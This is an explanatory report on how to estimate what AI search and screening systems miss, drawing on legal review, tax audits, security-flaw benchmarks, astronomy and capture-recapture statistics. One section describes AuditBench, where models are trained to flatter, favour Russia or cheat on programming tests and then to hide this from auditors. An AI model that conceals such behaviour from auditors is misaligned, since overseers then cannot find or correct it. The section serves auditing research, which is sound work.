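Suppose 150 of the 200 misses are among the 9,000 items just below the cutoff, and the other 50 are scattered through the remaining 990,000. If the auditors knew this in advance, the best split of 3,000 labels would be about 420 near the cutoff and 2,580 far from it. The estimate would be as precise as one from about 9,000 plain random draws. Even with scores this informative, most of the labels belong in the far group because it is so large.

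Auditors who trust the scores too much might label 2,500 items near the cutoff and only 500 far from it. Each true case they find in the far group counts as 1,980 misses in the estimate. Usually they will find none, estimate about 150 misses and report a recall of 84%. About one time in 40 they will find one, and the estimate will jump to about 2,130 misses and a recall of 27%. The method is still unbiased, but here it is less precise than plain random sampling.

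Stratification does even less to raise the guaranteed recall. Suppose the auditors label all 9,000 items near the cutoff, find the 150 misses there, and then sample 3,000 items from the rest and find no misses. The rest could still contain up to 988 misses, so after 12,000 labels the guaranteed recall is 41%. Labeling the items near the cutoff found three-quarters of the misses but removed less than 1% of the pool that could contain others.

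### Legal document review

People can badly misjudge recall when they see only what a search has found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested a keyword search system that lawyers were using on about 40,000 documents to prepare the defence of a large lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and believed they were getting them. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the lawyers had found about 20% of the relevant ones. Precision was close to 80%, so the lawyers were reading mostly relevant documents and saw no sign of a problem.

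In later systems, the software proposes a batch of documents, the lawyers label them, and the software retrains and proposes another batch. The lawyers have to decide when to stop. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) describe random sampling as the method of choice when a court or opponent requires a statistical guarantee, but often too expensive. Estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that means reading about 38,500 documents just for the estimate.

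Practitioners have sometimes used a much weaker test. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. In the running example, even if all 2,399 documents were irrelevant, the exact limit would guarantee a recall of only 39%. A later stopping rule uses the same number but no random sample. Lawyers stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one they have found.

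Other rules also rely only on documents the lawyers have already read. Some stop the review when recent batches contain few relevant documents. This makes economic sense because each further find costs more, but the software may have exhausted one kind of relevant document without ever learning to recognise another. Yang and colleagues' own rules estimate recall by adding up the software's scores for the unread documents, which works only if those scores are calibrated.

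Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, combine the two approaches. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, researchers screening studies let the software choose what they read until a simple rule suggests they have found enough. They then read the remaining documents in random order until a statistical test confirms that they have. If recall were still below the target, they would have missed at least a certain number of relevant documents. The test calculates how likely the random draws would then be to contain so few relevant documents, and the researchers can stop once that probability is below 5%.

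Random sampling is practical when the remaining pool is small. Suppose researchers have found 500 relevant studies and 12,000 remain unread. If recall were below 95%, at least 27 of the unread studies would be relevant, and about 1,260 random draws that turn up no relevant studies rule that out. In the running example, the same test for 95% recall takes about 67,000 draws.

### Screening by language models

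Language models can now read every record in a collection, and researchers have begun to use elusion tests to check what the models reject. In *TensorBound*, Li, Sha and Chen (2026) searched 7,509 public reports for a type of bug in which the software that runs AI models loses track of where a value is stored or when it is safe to use. Each report went through two separate model reviews, and a third settled disagreements. The models selected 780 reports for people to check, and people confirmed 264 of them as the right type of bug.

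To test the other 6,729 reports, which the models had rejected, two people independently labelled a random sample of 600 without seeing the models' decisions. They found four missed bugs, so the models had correctly rejected 99.3% of the sample. But four in 600 implies about 45 missed bugs among all 6,729. The models therefore found 264 of an estimated 309 bugs, a recall of 85.5% (95% interval 70.4% to 95.0%).

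Li and colleagues report both figures, but they set their pass mark beforehand for the first. The screening would pass if the sample showed that at least 95% of rejections were correct, which allowed up to 21 missed bugs among the 600. With 21 missed bugs, the estimated recall would have been about 53%. A team that needs high recall should set its pass mark for recall.

A survey of research on software vulnerabilities had a higher error rate among its rejections but a much higher recall. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, collected 2,112 candidate papers and screened them with keyword rules, an AI assistant and their own reading. They later re-read all 808 excluded papers and restored 217 of them, more than a quarter. The errors were not spread evenly, since 155 of the 217 papers came with something executable, such as a test or a working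 exploit.

That left 591 exclusions. Readers rechecked 122 of them, none of which they had first excluded themselves, and found seven that belonged in the survey. The sample included at least two papers from each of the 41 categories of reasons for exclusion, so Nong and colleagues weighted the results by category size. They estimate that 4.5% of the 591 exclusions were wrong, and that about 21 eligible papers remain among those nobody rechecked. Since the survey includes 1,522 papers, this gives a recall of 98.6%, with an interval from 97.5% to 99.8%.

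The vulnerability survey's exclusions were wrong nearly seven times as often as those in *TensorBound*, but the survey missed a far smaller share of what it was looking for because its excluded pool was less than half the size of its included set. In *TensorBound*, the excluded pool was 25 times the number of confirmed bugs.

The 98.6% applies only to papers that the searches retrieved. Nong and colleagues say they did not measure how many relevant papers their queries missed. They searched only in English, some databases limited the number of results, and the queries were more likely to return papers that use the expected vocabulary.

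### Random tax audits

Tax authorities face the same problem, except that the people they check bear part of the burden. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) directs most of its audits at returns that look likely to understate the tax owed. To learn what those audits miss, it also runs the National Research Program, which audits a stratified random sample of returns whether or not they look suspicious. The IRS weights the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally, and also uses them to improve the formulas it uses to select ordinary audits.

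Random audits are unpopular because many of them fall on people who have done nothing wrong and bring in little money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to use the same audits both to recover money and to make estimates for the whole population. Returns are selected at random, with a higher chance for those that a model predicts will yield more money, but returns that look unpromising can still be selected. Because the chances are known, the IRS can weight each audited return by how many similar returns it represents and get an unbiased population estimate. In tests on IRS data, the method recovered about as much money as methods designed mainly to find evasion.

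The design also fits the rule about fresh labels. If the IRS sets each return's chance of being audited before that year's audits begin, it can use the results first to estimate evasion and then to retrain the model for the following year. But it has to keep some chance of auditing returns that the model rates as low-risk, or it can't estimate how much evasion it misses among them.

Even a random audit finds only what the auditor can recognise. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared the IRS's random audits with information from targeted enforcement, and found that the random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. The random sample included people who evaded tax in these ways, but ordinary audits did not uncover what they had hidden.

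### When the reviewers make mistakes

The limits so far depend on the reviewers labelling every sampled item correctly, which Tang and colleagues explicitly assume for their chart reviews. A few wrong labels make little difference when cases are common, but can matter more than everything else in the audit when cases are rare.

If reviewers overlook some true cases but recognise at least a share s of them, auditors can correct the limit on misses by dividing it by s, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show. In the running example, if reviewers recognise only 80% of true cases, the limit after 3,000 clean draws rises from 997 misses to about 1,250, and the guaranteed recall falls from 44.5% to 39%. If they recognise only half, it falls to 29%.

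Estimating s is difficult. Reviewers' success with the AI's leads is a poor guide, because the cases an AI misses are often hard for people too, like the faint lenses in the Euclid search. Reviewers may also look less carefully at items they know the AI rejected. Li and colleagues hid the models' decisions from their reviewers, and Nong and colleagues withheld the original reasons for exclusion when they re-read their 808 papers. Auditors can also mix some of the AI's leads into the sample, so that reviewers don't expect every item to be irrelevant.

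Wrongly accepting a few items can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the running example has 200 misses, and reviewers wrongly accept one irrelevant item in a thousand. Among 3,000 draws, they will report on average about three false finds and 0.6 real ones. The estimate of misses will then average about 1,200, six times the true number, and recall will appear to be 40% when it is really 80%. These errors raise the upper limit on misses, so a guarantee based on that limit still holds but is too cautious. Wrongly accepting irrelevant items among the leads instead inflates the number of cases found and makes recall look better than it is.

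False finds take little work to correct, because a second person has to recheck only the few items that the first one accepted. Overlooked cases take more, because they could be anywhere among the thousands of items labelled irrelevant. Li and colleagues had two people read all 600 reports. The two agreed on 592 (98.7%), but the eight disagreements were still twice as many as the four missed bugs in their final count. Each bug in the sample represents about 11 in the excluded pool, so one more would have lowered the estimated recall from 85.5% to about 82%, and one fewer would have raised it to about 89%.

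In some fields, such as software security, nobody can reliably label an item as irrelevant. A working exploit proves that software has a flaw, but a failed attempt to write one doesn't prove that it has none. Nong and colleagues note that the field has no affordable, general way to establish whether code is vulnerable. An elusion test of a flaw-finding AI would require experts to audit, from scratch, a random sample of the code it passed over, which is much harder than confirming a flaw the AI has already described. If the experts found nothing, they could conclude only that the AI had missed few of the flaws they were able to find.

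## Tests in which the true cases are already known

Experts may be unable to certify that a piece of code has no flaws, but they can check whether an AI finds a flaw they already know about. In a known-answer test, testers run the AI on material whose true cases they know, without revealing those cases, and count how many it proposes. The share of known cases it proposes is its recall on them. Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers this way.

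These tests can be small because the number of cases they need does not depend on how rare true cases are. If an AI finds 80 of 100 known flaws, the 95% interval for its recall on flaws of that kind runs from 71% to 87%, even if only one file in 10,000 contains such a flaw. In the running example, an elusion test needed about 14,900 random draws from the excluded pool to guarantee 80% recall. But a known-answer test uses stand-ins for the actual misses that an elusion test samples, so its result carries over to a real search only if the AI finds the stand-ins about as easily as the true cases that nobody knows about.

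In *SoK*, a review of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rate each system by its precision, on the grounds that nobody knows which flaws it misses in real software. They treat results on planted flaws as supplementary evidence.

### Planting cases and replaying history

Testers can make their own true cases and plant them in real material, as Holloway and colleagues did with simulated lenses. They then know exactly what is there and can choose how many cases to plant and how faint to make them. They must assume that planted cases resemble natural ones in whatever makes a case easy or hard to find, and that planting leaves no other trace. For example, a flaw inserted by hand in code may stand out because its style differs from that of the code around it.

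Testers can also restore the material to its state before somebody discovered a true case and check whether the AI finds it. The cases are real, but they are only the ones that somebody managed to find. The AI must not already have learned about the discovery, which is hard to ensure when the discovery is public and the AI was trained on much of the internet.

Both designs need a rule for deciding when a finding matches the known case. The rule is simple for lenses, because the AI either proposes the image or doesn't. For software flaws, the choice of rule can change the result more than the choice of AI does.

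### Replaying past software flaws

Several companies offer AI agents that review a proposed code change for security flaws before developers merge it into a program. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models at this job. Its test set, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes from nine widely used projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. All but seven of the changes introduced a security flaw, and those seven were repairs that failed to remove one. Developers fixed the flaws between January 2025 and June 2026.

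Security records usually name the change that fixed a flaw but not the change that caused it, so an AI agent traced each flaw back to a likely origin. To confirm the origin, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on the code before the suspected change, after it, and after the repair. The attack had to succeed on the second version and fail on the other two. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases. People judged the other 48 from the source code and other available evidence, for instance when a flaw depended on the exact timing of two processes.

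Each model had access to the change, the developer's description of it and the whole code base, but not the project's history or the web. It returned a list of findings, and Claude Opus 5.5, acting as judge, credited the model only if a finding explained what caused the known flaw. Opus 5.5 was also one of the tested models, but a second judge, Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings. When Yang and colleagues examined 25 of the disagreements by hand, they agreed with Opus on 21.

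| Model | Flaws found (of 265) | Recall | Right file, wrong mechanism | Recall if those counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 46 | 95% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 39 | 91% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 62 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 58 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 82 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 63 | 80% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 66 | 80% |
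| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 110 | 74% |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, but if their misses were independent, fewer than one flaw would be expected to escape all eight. Thirteen of the 23 are logic errors, in which the program follows a faulty rule, such as one that omits a permission check. Average recall was 51.5% on logic errors and 73.1% on flaws in how the program uses memory. Recall was also lower for flaws whose cause spread over five or more files (38.5%) than for those whose cause lay in a single file (about 70%).

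Recall also depends on the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. OpenAI's Codex Security tool lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 sol by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points on the 260 pairs of tasks it completed, at about ten times the median cost. The tool found six of the 23 flaws that all eight models had missed, but each of those six reports contained between 14 and 32 findings, so a developer who read only the first few might not have reached the right one.

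#### What counts as a miss

The eight models missed a flaw 779 times. In 68% of these misses, the model reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. In another 22% it reported nothing, and in 9% it reported problems only in other files. The models almost always opened the right file, but the change nearly always showed them where that file was.

In one case, a nine-line change to the data-transfer program curl left a pointer to memory that the program later frees, so an attacker might be able to control what the program reads there. All eight models reported a problem in that file. Four reported that the program fails to free the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake, and the three GPT models labeled the line a logic bug.

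The last column of the table shows recall if the judge gave credit for any report in the right file. Average recall would rise from 63% to 88%, and GLM 5.3 would move from third place to first with 98%. This rule would be too generous, because a model that reported a problem in every file would get full credit. When Yang and colleagues ran every model on a repaired version of each change, the models still reported something in the relevant file about three-quarters of the time.

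These misses differ from flaws the AI doesn't report at all, because the AI pointed to the right file but described the wrong flaw. It proposed a true case if the unit of search is a file, but missed one if the unit is a flaw. A reviewer who takes the report as a reason to study the file may find the real flaw. One who checks only whether the program fails to free the memory will find that it doesn't and close the report as a false alarm, leaving the real flaw in place. The false alarms in a project's records may therefore include some of the AI's misses, and a team that discards those records loses an easy way to look for them.

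The 68% figure depends on the judge, because Yang and colleagues did not recheck most of those rejections. For the curl flaw, GLM 5.3 identified where the pointer led but classified the flaw as only a leak and a possible future hazard. As the judge, Sonnet 4.6 would have credited this answer, but Opus 5.5 did not.

#### One company's own flaws

Public records of flaws contain little information about mistakes specific to one company's code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, therefore tested three models on flaws that their employer, Airbnb, had already fixed. The flaws were found by outside researchers who report bugs for a reward, security firms that Airbnb hires to attack its systems, and Airbnb's own engineers.

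In one test, the models reviewed 40 changes that had each introduced a flaw. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57% of the flaws (95% interval 42% to 72%). In the other test, the models started from a list of files and searched 49 snapshots of the code, each from just before a fix. Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 71% of the flaws (58% to 82%) with its original instructions. After an attempt to improve the instructions, it found one fewer flaw, or 69% (56% to 81%).

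If a search with 57% recall had produced the 800 confirmed leads in the running example, it would have missed about 590 true cases. The ends of the recall interval correspond to about 320 and 1,100 misses. The interval accounts only for chance in which flaws were among the 40, not for the possibility that flaws nobody at Airbnb has found are harder to detect.

The two tests ranked the models differently. When reviewing changes, Sonnet 4.6 found only 32% of the flaws. Opus 4.7 found 18%, and on 12 of the 40 changes it opened no files and reported nothing. The instructions for reviewing changes told the models to stay silent about theoretical problems and not to raise noise, while the instructions for searching snapshots told them to explore. Recall therefore depends on the task and instructions as well as the model, so a company that measures recall on snapshots can't assume the same figure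 for the tool that reviews its daily changes.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also had to leave out flaws without a linked fix and, from the first test, those that arose from several changes together. For the second test, they kept a flaw only if an AI judge that had read its description recognised it in the code before the fix but not after. This check removes mistaken records, but probably also some of the subtlest flaws, which a searcher is most likely to miss.

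The test gives no credit for finding problems other than the known flaw. In snapshots where Sonnet 4.6 missed that flaw, it reported about five other problems on average, some of which may be real. GPT-5.5 judged every model's findings, including its own, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri have not measured whether it favoured its own.

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The largest planting exercise in software was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of these, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not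 planted.

The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, so it does not describe any one of them. Although the organisers planted the flaws themselves, their count had to be corrected. DARPA originally gave it as 70, which would have made the recall 77%.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of the competition, that most of the planted flaws were written by hand but modelled on past ones. The organisers wrote new flaws so that language models could not have seen them in training. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast about the final, the programme's manager says that no person or model had seen the flaws before.

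The design also made the search easier than an open-ended one. Each scored project came with small test programs that feed input into the code, and a system had to trigger the flaw through one of them. Requiring this gives a conclusive check, but it leaves out flaws that none of the programs can reach. Zhang and colleagues report that 30 of the 63 flaws were in code changes of at most 1,407 lines. The changes without a planted flaw ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million.

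A member of the third-placed team told DARPA that his team had expected to handle problems planted for them to solve, and were surprised that their system also found real flaws. The 18 real flaws that the systems found show that their ability was not limited to planted flaws, but they don't give a recall figure for real ones.

### Known answers in science

Astronomers plant known cases more systematically. NASA's Kepler telescope watched stars for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of them. An initial search detected dips in brightness, and a program called the Robovetter then decided which of them looked like planets. For the final Kepler catalogue, published in 2018, Susan Thompson and colleagues added artificial dips to the telescope data and ran them through the same software. Astronomers call this method injection and recovery, and they use the term "completeness"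 for the recall it measures.

The Robovetter accepted more than 85% of the artificial planets with orbits shorter than 100 days. For weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days around stars roughly like the Sun, it accepted 76.7%. These figures exclude dips that the earlier search failed to detect, which need a separate test. The team also turned the data upside down and shuffled it in time, which removes real planets but keeps much of the noise, and counted how many false planets the program accepted. They estimated that only 50.5% of the catalogue's candidates in the weak, long-orbit group were not noise.

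Injection works well here because a planet's dip depends on a few quantities, mainly the sizes of the planet and its star and the time the planet takes to orbit. Astronomers can plant dips for every combination, measure completeness for each, and use it to correct their planet counts. If they find 30 planets of a kind for which completeness is 60%, they can estimate that there are 50. They don't need to assume that the planets they know are typical, because they can plant dips for kinds of planet that nobody has found.

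#### A long tail of missed studies

Medical reviewers instead rerun old reviews, since they have decades of finished ones. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, repeated the database searches for 25 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough reviews of medical evidence. They then had GPT-5 rank the resulting 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to belong in the review. The original reviewers had included 1,123 of them.

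GPT-5 placed 72% of the included abstracts in the top 15% of its rankings, and the rest were scattered through the remaining 85%. One report of a study's main results ranked below 89% of the abstracts, and one supplementary report (a category that includes protocols and interim analyses) ranked below 96%. A team that wanted to find every included report would have had to read almost the whole list. A second program, ASReviewLab, which learns from the reviewer's decisions, still missed 11% of the included reports after 500 abstracts per review.

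Sung and colleagues conclude that people still have to read every abstract if they need every eligible study. The researchers can't explain why some eligible studies ranked so low, so a review team can't tell in advance which studies need a second look.

#### Misses that change a result

Social scientists often use language models to sort records into categories and then calculate with the results, so it matters to them which cases the model misses as well as how many. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a small language model had labelled as remote or not. Employers had also recorded whether each job was remote, so every label could be checked against the employer's answer.

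About 95% of the jobs that the model labelled remote were described as remote in the posting. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and these paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it found. The model recognised short postings that announce remote work at the top, but tended to miss long ones that mention it once. Long postings are usually for better-paid jobs, so remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than other jobs, when the corrected figure is about 15%.

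Farahat then kept the number of misses the same in each group of similar jobs but chose them at random. About two-thirds of the error disappeared, so that share had arisen because the missed jobs were the better-paid ones in their groups. The remaining third came from the number of misses. From a recall figure of 45%, researchers would have known that many jobs were missing, but not that their pay estimate was too low. To learn that, they would have to compare the known cases that the model missed with those it found, which they can do using the results of the same known-answer test.

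The known answers were not entirely reliable either. Farahat read the postings that the model had apparently mislabelled as remote and found that 86% of them were remote according to their own text, so the employer's field was wrong for those postings.

### Planted behaviours in AI models

AI developers also need to know whether a search would find something wrong with a model, such as a hidden loyalty or a habit of cheating. There are few past discoveries to replay, so developers train models to misbehave and ask auditors to find out how. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tests, and then trained not to confess to it.

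The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each target model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if at least one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most helpful extra tool used another model to write many different openings for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine the target's internal workings helped less.

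The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, which these averages do not show. Some models learned it from documents that describe it, and others from example conversations that demonstrate it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of planting best imitates a dangerous behaviour that arises on its own. They also suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because they come from narrow training that changes only a small part of the model.

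*How to train your model organism* (2026), an experiment with biases planted in medical models, provides further evidence of this. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditing agent discovered it through conversation (a correlation of 0.79). Success in such a test may therefore depend largely on how readily the model talks about the planted behaviour.

A planted behaviour can also fail to take hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models for their planted behaviours before testing a new auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven. Without the check, an auditor could be penalised for missing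 a behaviour that was barely present. The check also limits the test to behaviours that are obvious under the right prompts, so the perfect score is little evidence that the method can find fainter ones.

### Are known cases easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a known case is one that somebody was able to find or thought to plant. The cases that matter are those that nobody has found or thought of. If k is the share of all true cases that are like the known ones, then

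recall = k × (recall on cases like the known ones) + (1 − k) × (recall on the others)

and the test measures only one of the three numbers on the right. Suppose a program has 2,000 flaws, and 500 of them are of a kind that people find. An AI finds 400 of these 500, but only 300 of the other 1,500. A replay of past discoveries will put its recall at 80%, when it is really 35%.

Flaws that people overlook because the cause is spread over many files are probably hard for an AI too, and SecPRBench shows lower recall on them. All three models in the Airbnb study consistently missed certain kinds of flaw, including errors in business rules and attacks that pass through a long chain of services. Bounty hunters and hired testers probably find fewer of these flaws as well, so a collection of past discoveries will contain too few of them.

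SecPRBench may also underestimate how well an AI would do if it reviewed all proposed changes. Every change in it had already passed the project's own review, so the collection leaves out flaws that were obvious enough for human reviewers to catch. Yang and colleagues found no clear link between how long a flaw had stayed in the code and whether the models found it. If flaws that people overlook for years were much harder for an AI to find, recall should have been lower for long-lived flaws. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the comparison did not adjust for the project or the type of flaw, and somebody eventually found every flaw in the collection.

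Since the bias more often makes the AI look better than it is, a bad result is usually more informative than a good one. GPT-5 ranked some studies near the bottom that the Cochrane reviewers had found, even though it had an example of an included study to guide it. It is hard to see why GPT-5 would do better on studies that the reviewers had overlooked.

#### Using recent cases

A model may do well on a past flaw because its training data described the fix. Testers can reduce this risk by using flaws that developers fixed after the model's training data ends. Yang and colleagues compared recall on older and newer flaws for five of their eight models. After adjusting for the mix of projects and flaw types, recall on the newer flaws was 6 to 10 percentage points lower for four models and 3 points higher for GPT-6 sol. All five differences could be due to chance. For GPT-6 luna, the adjusted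 comparison included only 28 newer flaws, and the interval for the difference runs from 26 points lower to 14 points higher.

Three of the four leading models could not be tested this way, because the training data for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 extends to June 2026, when the collection ends, and GLM 5.3 has no published cutoff. Newer models' training data will cover newer flaws, so a replay test needs a constant supply of fresh cases. Private cases, such as Airbnb's internal tickets, avoid this problem because a model is unlikely to have trained on them, but outsiders can't repeat the test. Using recent cases also doesn't answer the main objection, because every flaw in the collection is still one that somebody found.

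#### Combining several routes of discovery

Testers can also use flaws that were found in different ways, as Airbnb did. Outside attackers notice different flaws than engineers who know the code do, so a combined collection should have fewer gaps. If an AI has similar recall on the flaws each group found, the result is less likely to depend on one group's habits.

Checking this takes more cases than most companies have. Forty flaws split across three routes give about 13 per route, and if an AI finds 7 of 13, the confidence interval for the share it finds runs from 29% to 77%. The routes can also share a bias. Flaws in access permissions were heavily over-represented across Airbnb's records, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had to use their judgement to decide how many to keep. As AI systems make more of the discoveries, a replay will increasingly measure whether one AI finds what another already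 found. This effect still seems small in public records. Lbath and colleagues count an AI system among the named finders in 2.4% to 2.8% of new vulnerability records per quarter in 2026, although finders don't always say when they used one.

#### Planting more varied cases

Planting is the only one of these designs that can include cases nobody has ever found. AuditBench shows why variety in planting matters, since a team that had planted behaviours only through documents would have greatly overestimated its auditor. Reporting recall separately for each kind of planted case is safer than averaging, because the average depends on how many of each kind the testers happened to plant. Users who later learn that one kind is more common in practice can then reweight the results.

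Reweighting can't correct for kinds of cases that nobody planted. Astronomers can cover the whole range because they know from physics what the dip in a star's light looks like when a planet passes in front of it. No theory covers all the ways software can fail or a model can come to misbehave, so testers in those fields can only vary the features they think of, and they are likely to overlook some of the same possibilities as the people who designed the search. New planted cases can also end up in a model's training data. DARPA planned to publish its challenges after the final so that others could experiment with them, and a model trained on those files will have seen the answers.

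## Comparing what different searchers find

Testers can estimate an AI's recall without planting known cases if another searcher has found some true cases in the same material. They check what share of those cases the AI also proposed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area when they can catch only some of them.

### The two-search estimate

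Suppose searchers A and B go through the same material without seeing each other's results, and reviewers confirm every case that either of them finds. A finds a true cases, B finds b, and m cases are on both lists. The total number of true cases, N, is unknown. If the searches are conditionally independent, A should find about the same share of B's cases as of all cases:

m / b ≈ a / N

The right side is A's recall, so the share of B's finds that A also found is an estimate of it. Rearranging gives an estimate of the total:

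N ≈ a × b / m

In the running example, A is the AI, with 800 confirmed leads. Suppose B finds 500 true cases. If 400 of them are among the AI's 800, the AI's recall is about 80% and it missed about 200 cases. If only 50 are, its recall is about 10% and it missed about 7,200. Only the overlap with B's list distinguishes the two situations. Comparing the lists also takes far fewer checks than an elusion test to give a precise figure. If the AI found 400 of B's 500 cases, the 95% interval for its recall is 76% to 83%.

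The method takes less work because it relies on an assumption. Nobody has checked the items that neither searcher proposed, so the earlier argument about two worlds applies to them too. If the material contained another 5,000 true cases that neither searcher could recognise, a, b and m would not change.

The formula dates from Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Statistical agencies now use it to measure how much of a population an official list covers, as Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) explain in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*. They note that if the two lists are independent, only one has to include every member of the population with the same probability. A correctly labelled random sample of everything searched meets this condition by design, so the Euclid team's 50,000 random images can serve as an ideal second searcher. With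 any other second searcher, the analyst has to argue that the condition holds.

The security researcher Dan Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using the method on software vulnerabilities. He wanted to know whether they are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw out of six makes a program noticeably safer, but fixing one out of 6,000 makes almost no difference. He explains the method with frogs. Someone catches and bands 41 frogs, returns a week later, catches 62 and finds that six have bands. The formula gives about 424 frogs. It tends to run high when few animals turn up twice, so Geer recommends a corrected version, which gives 377:

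N ≈ (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Geer credits Vander Wiel and Votta with bringing capture-recapture to software engineering in 1993. They treated the reviewers of a software design as the searchers and the design's faults as the animals being counted. Geer knew of nobody who had used the method to count undiscovered vulnerabilities. He suggested starting with three or more independent teams of hired attackers on the same target.

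### What makes the overlap misleading

If the searches aren't independent, the formula gives N / r instead of N, where r is the actual number of shared finds divided by the number that independent searches would share.

Unequal difficulty raises r above 1 because both searchers find the same cases easy, even if neither has copied the other or has any special weakness. In the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard cases, the two searchers share about 82 finds instead of 50, so r is 1.64. The formula then gives a total of 122 instead of 200, and each searcher's recall appears to be 82% when it is 50%.

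Vander Wiel and Votta's remedy is to sort the cases into groups of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each. In this example, each searcher finds 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones, and on average they share 81 easy cases and one hard one. Those averages give the correct estimates of 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 easy cases and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 hard ones. But the number of hard cases they share varies by chance. About a third of the time they share none, and the basic formula gives no answer. If they share two, it gives 50 hard cases. Vander Wiel and Votta therefore advise using only groups large enough for several reviewers to find some of the same faults. The hardest cases account for most of the misses and are the least likely to form such a group.

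r falls below 1 when searchers concentrate on different areas. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, half in its networking code and half in its file-handling code. Searcher A finds 80 of the networking flaws and 20 of the others, and B does the reverse. They share about 32 finds, instead of the 50 expected if their finds were independent, so the formula gives about 310 flaws. If each had searched only its own half, they would share no finds and the estimate would be infinite. Random gaps in coverage don't inflate the estimate this way. An AI agent that happens to open different files on each run has lower recall, but its finds can still be independent of another searcher's.

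The formula also depends on reviewers recognising when two reports describe the same case. Dasylva and colleagues point out that a missed match, or false negative, makes a list's coverage look too low, while wrongly matching reports of different cases usually makes it look too high. In the running example, if reviewers recognise only 300 of the 400 shared cases, the AI's recall appears to be 60%, and the estimate of its misses rises from 200 to 533. Flaws are harder to match than people, who have names and birth dates. One good test is whether a single repair stops both demonstrations from working, although Geer warns that one patch may fix several flaws.

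| Problem | Shared finds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The same cases are hard for both searchers | Too many | Too small |
| Neither searcher can recognise some kinds of case | Too many | Too small |
| One searcher follows up the other's finds | Too many | Too small |
| The searchers concentrate on different material | Too few | Too large |
| Reviewers fail to match reports of the same case | Too few | Too large |
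| Developers fix one searcher's finds before the other looks | Too few | Too large |
| Each list contains its own unconfirmed false alarms | Too few for the length of the lists | Too large |

A team can remove most of the problems that make the total too large by giving both searchers the same frozen copy of the material, confirming every find and comparing the reports by hand. These precautions don't remove shared difficulty. With them in place, a small overlap is therefore strong evidence that the AI misses a lot, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that it misses little.

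### A fuzzer and an AI in Chrome

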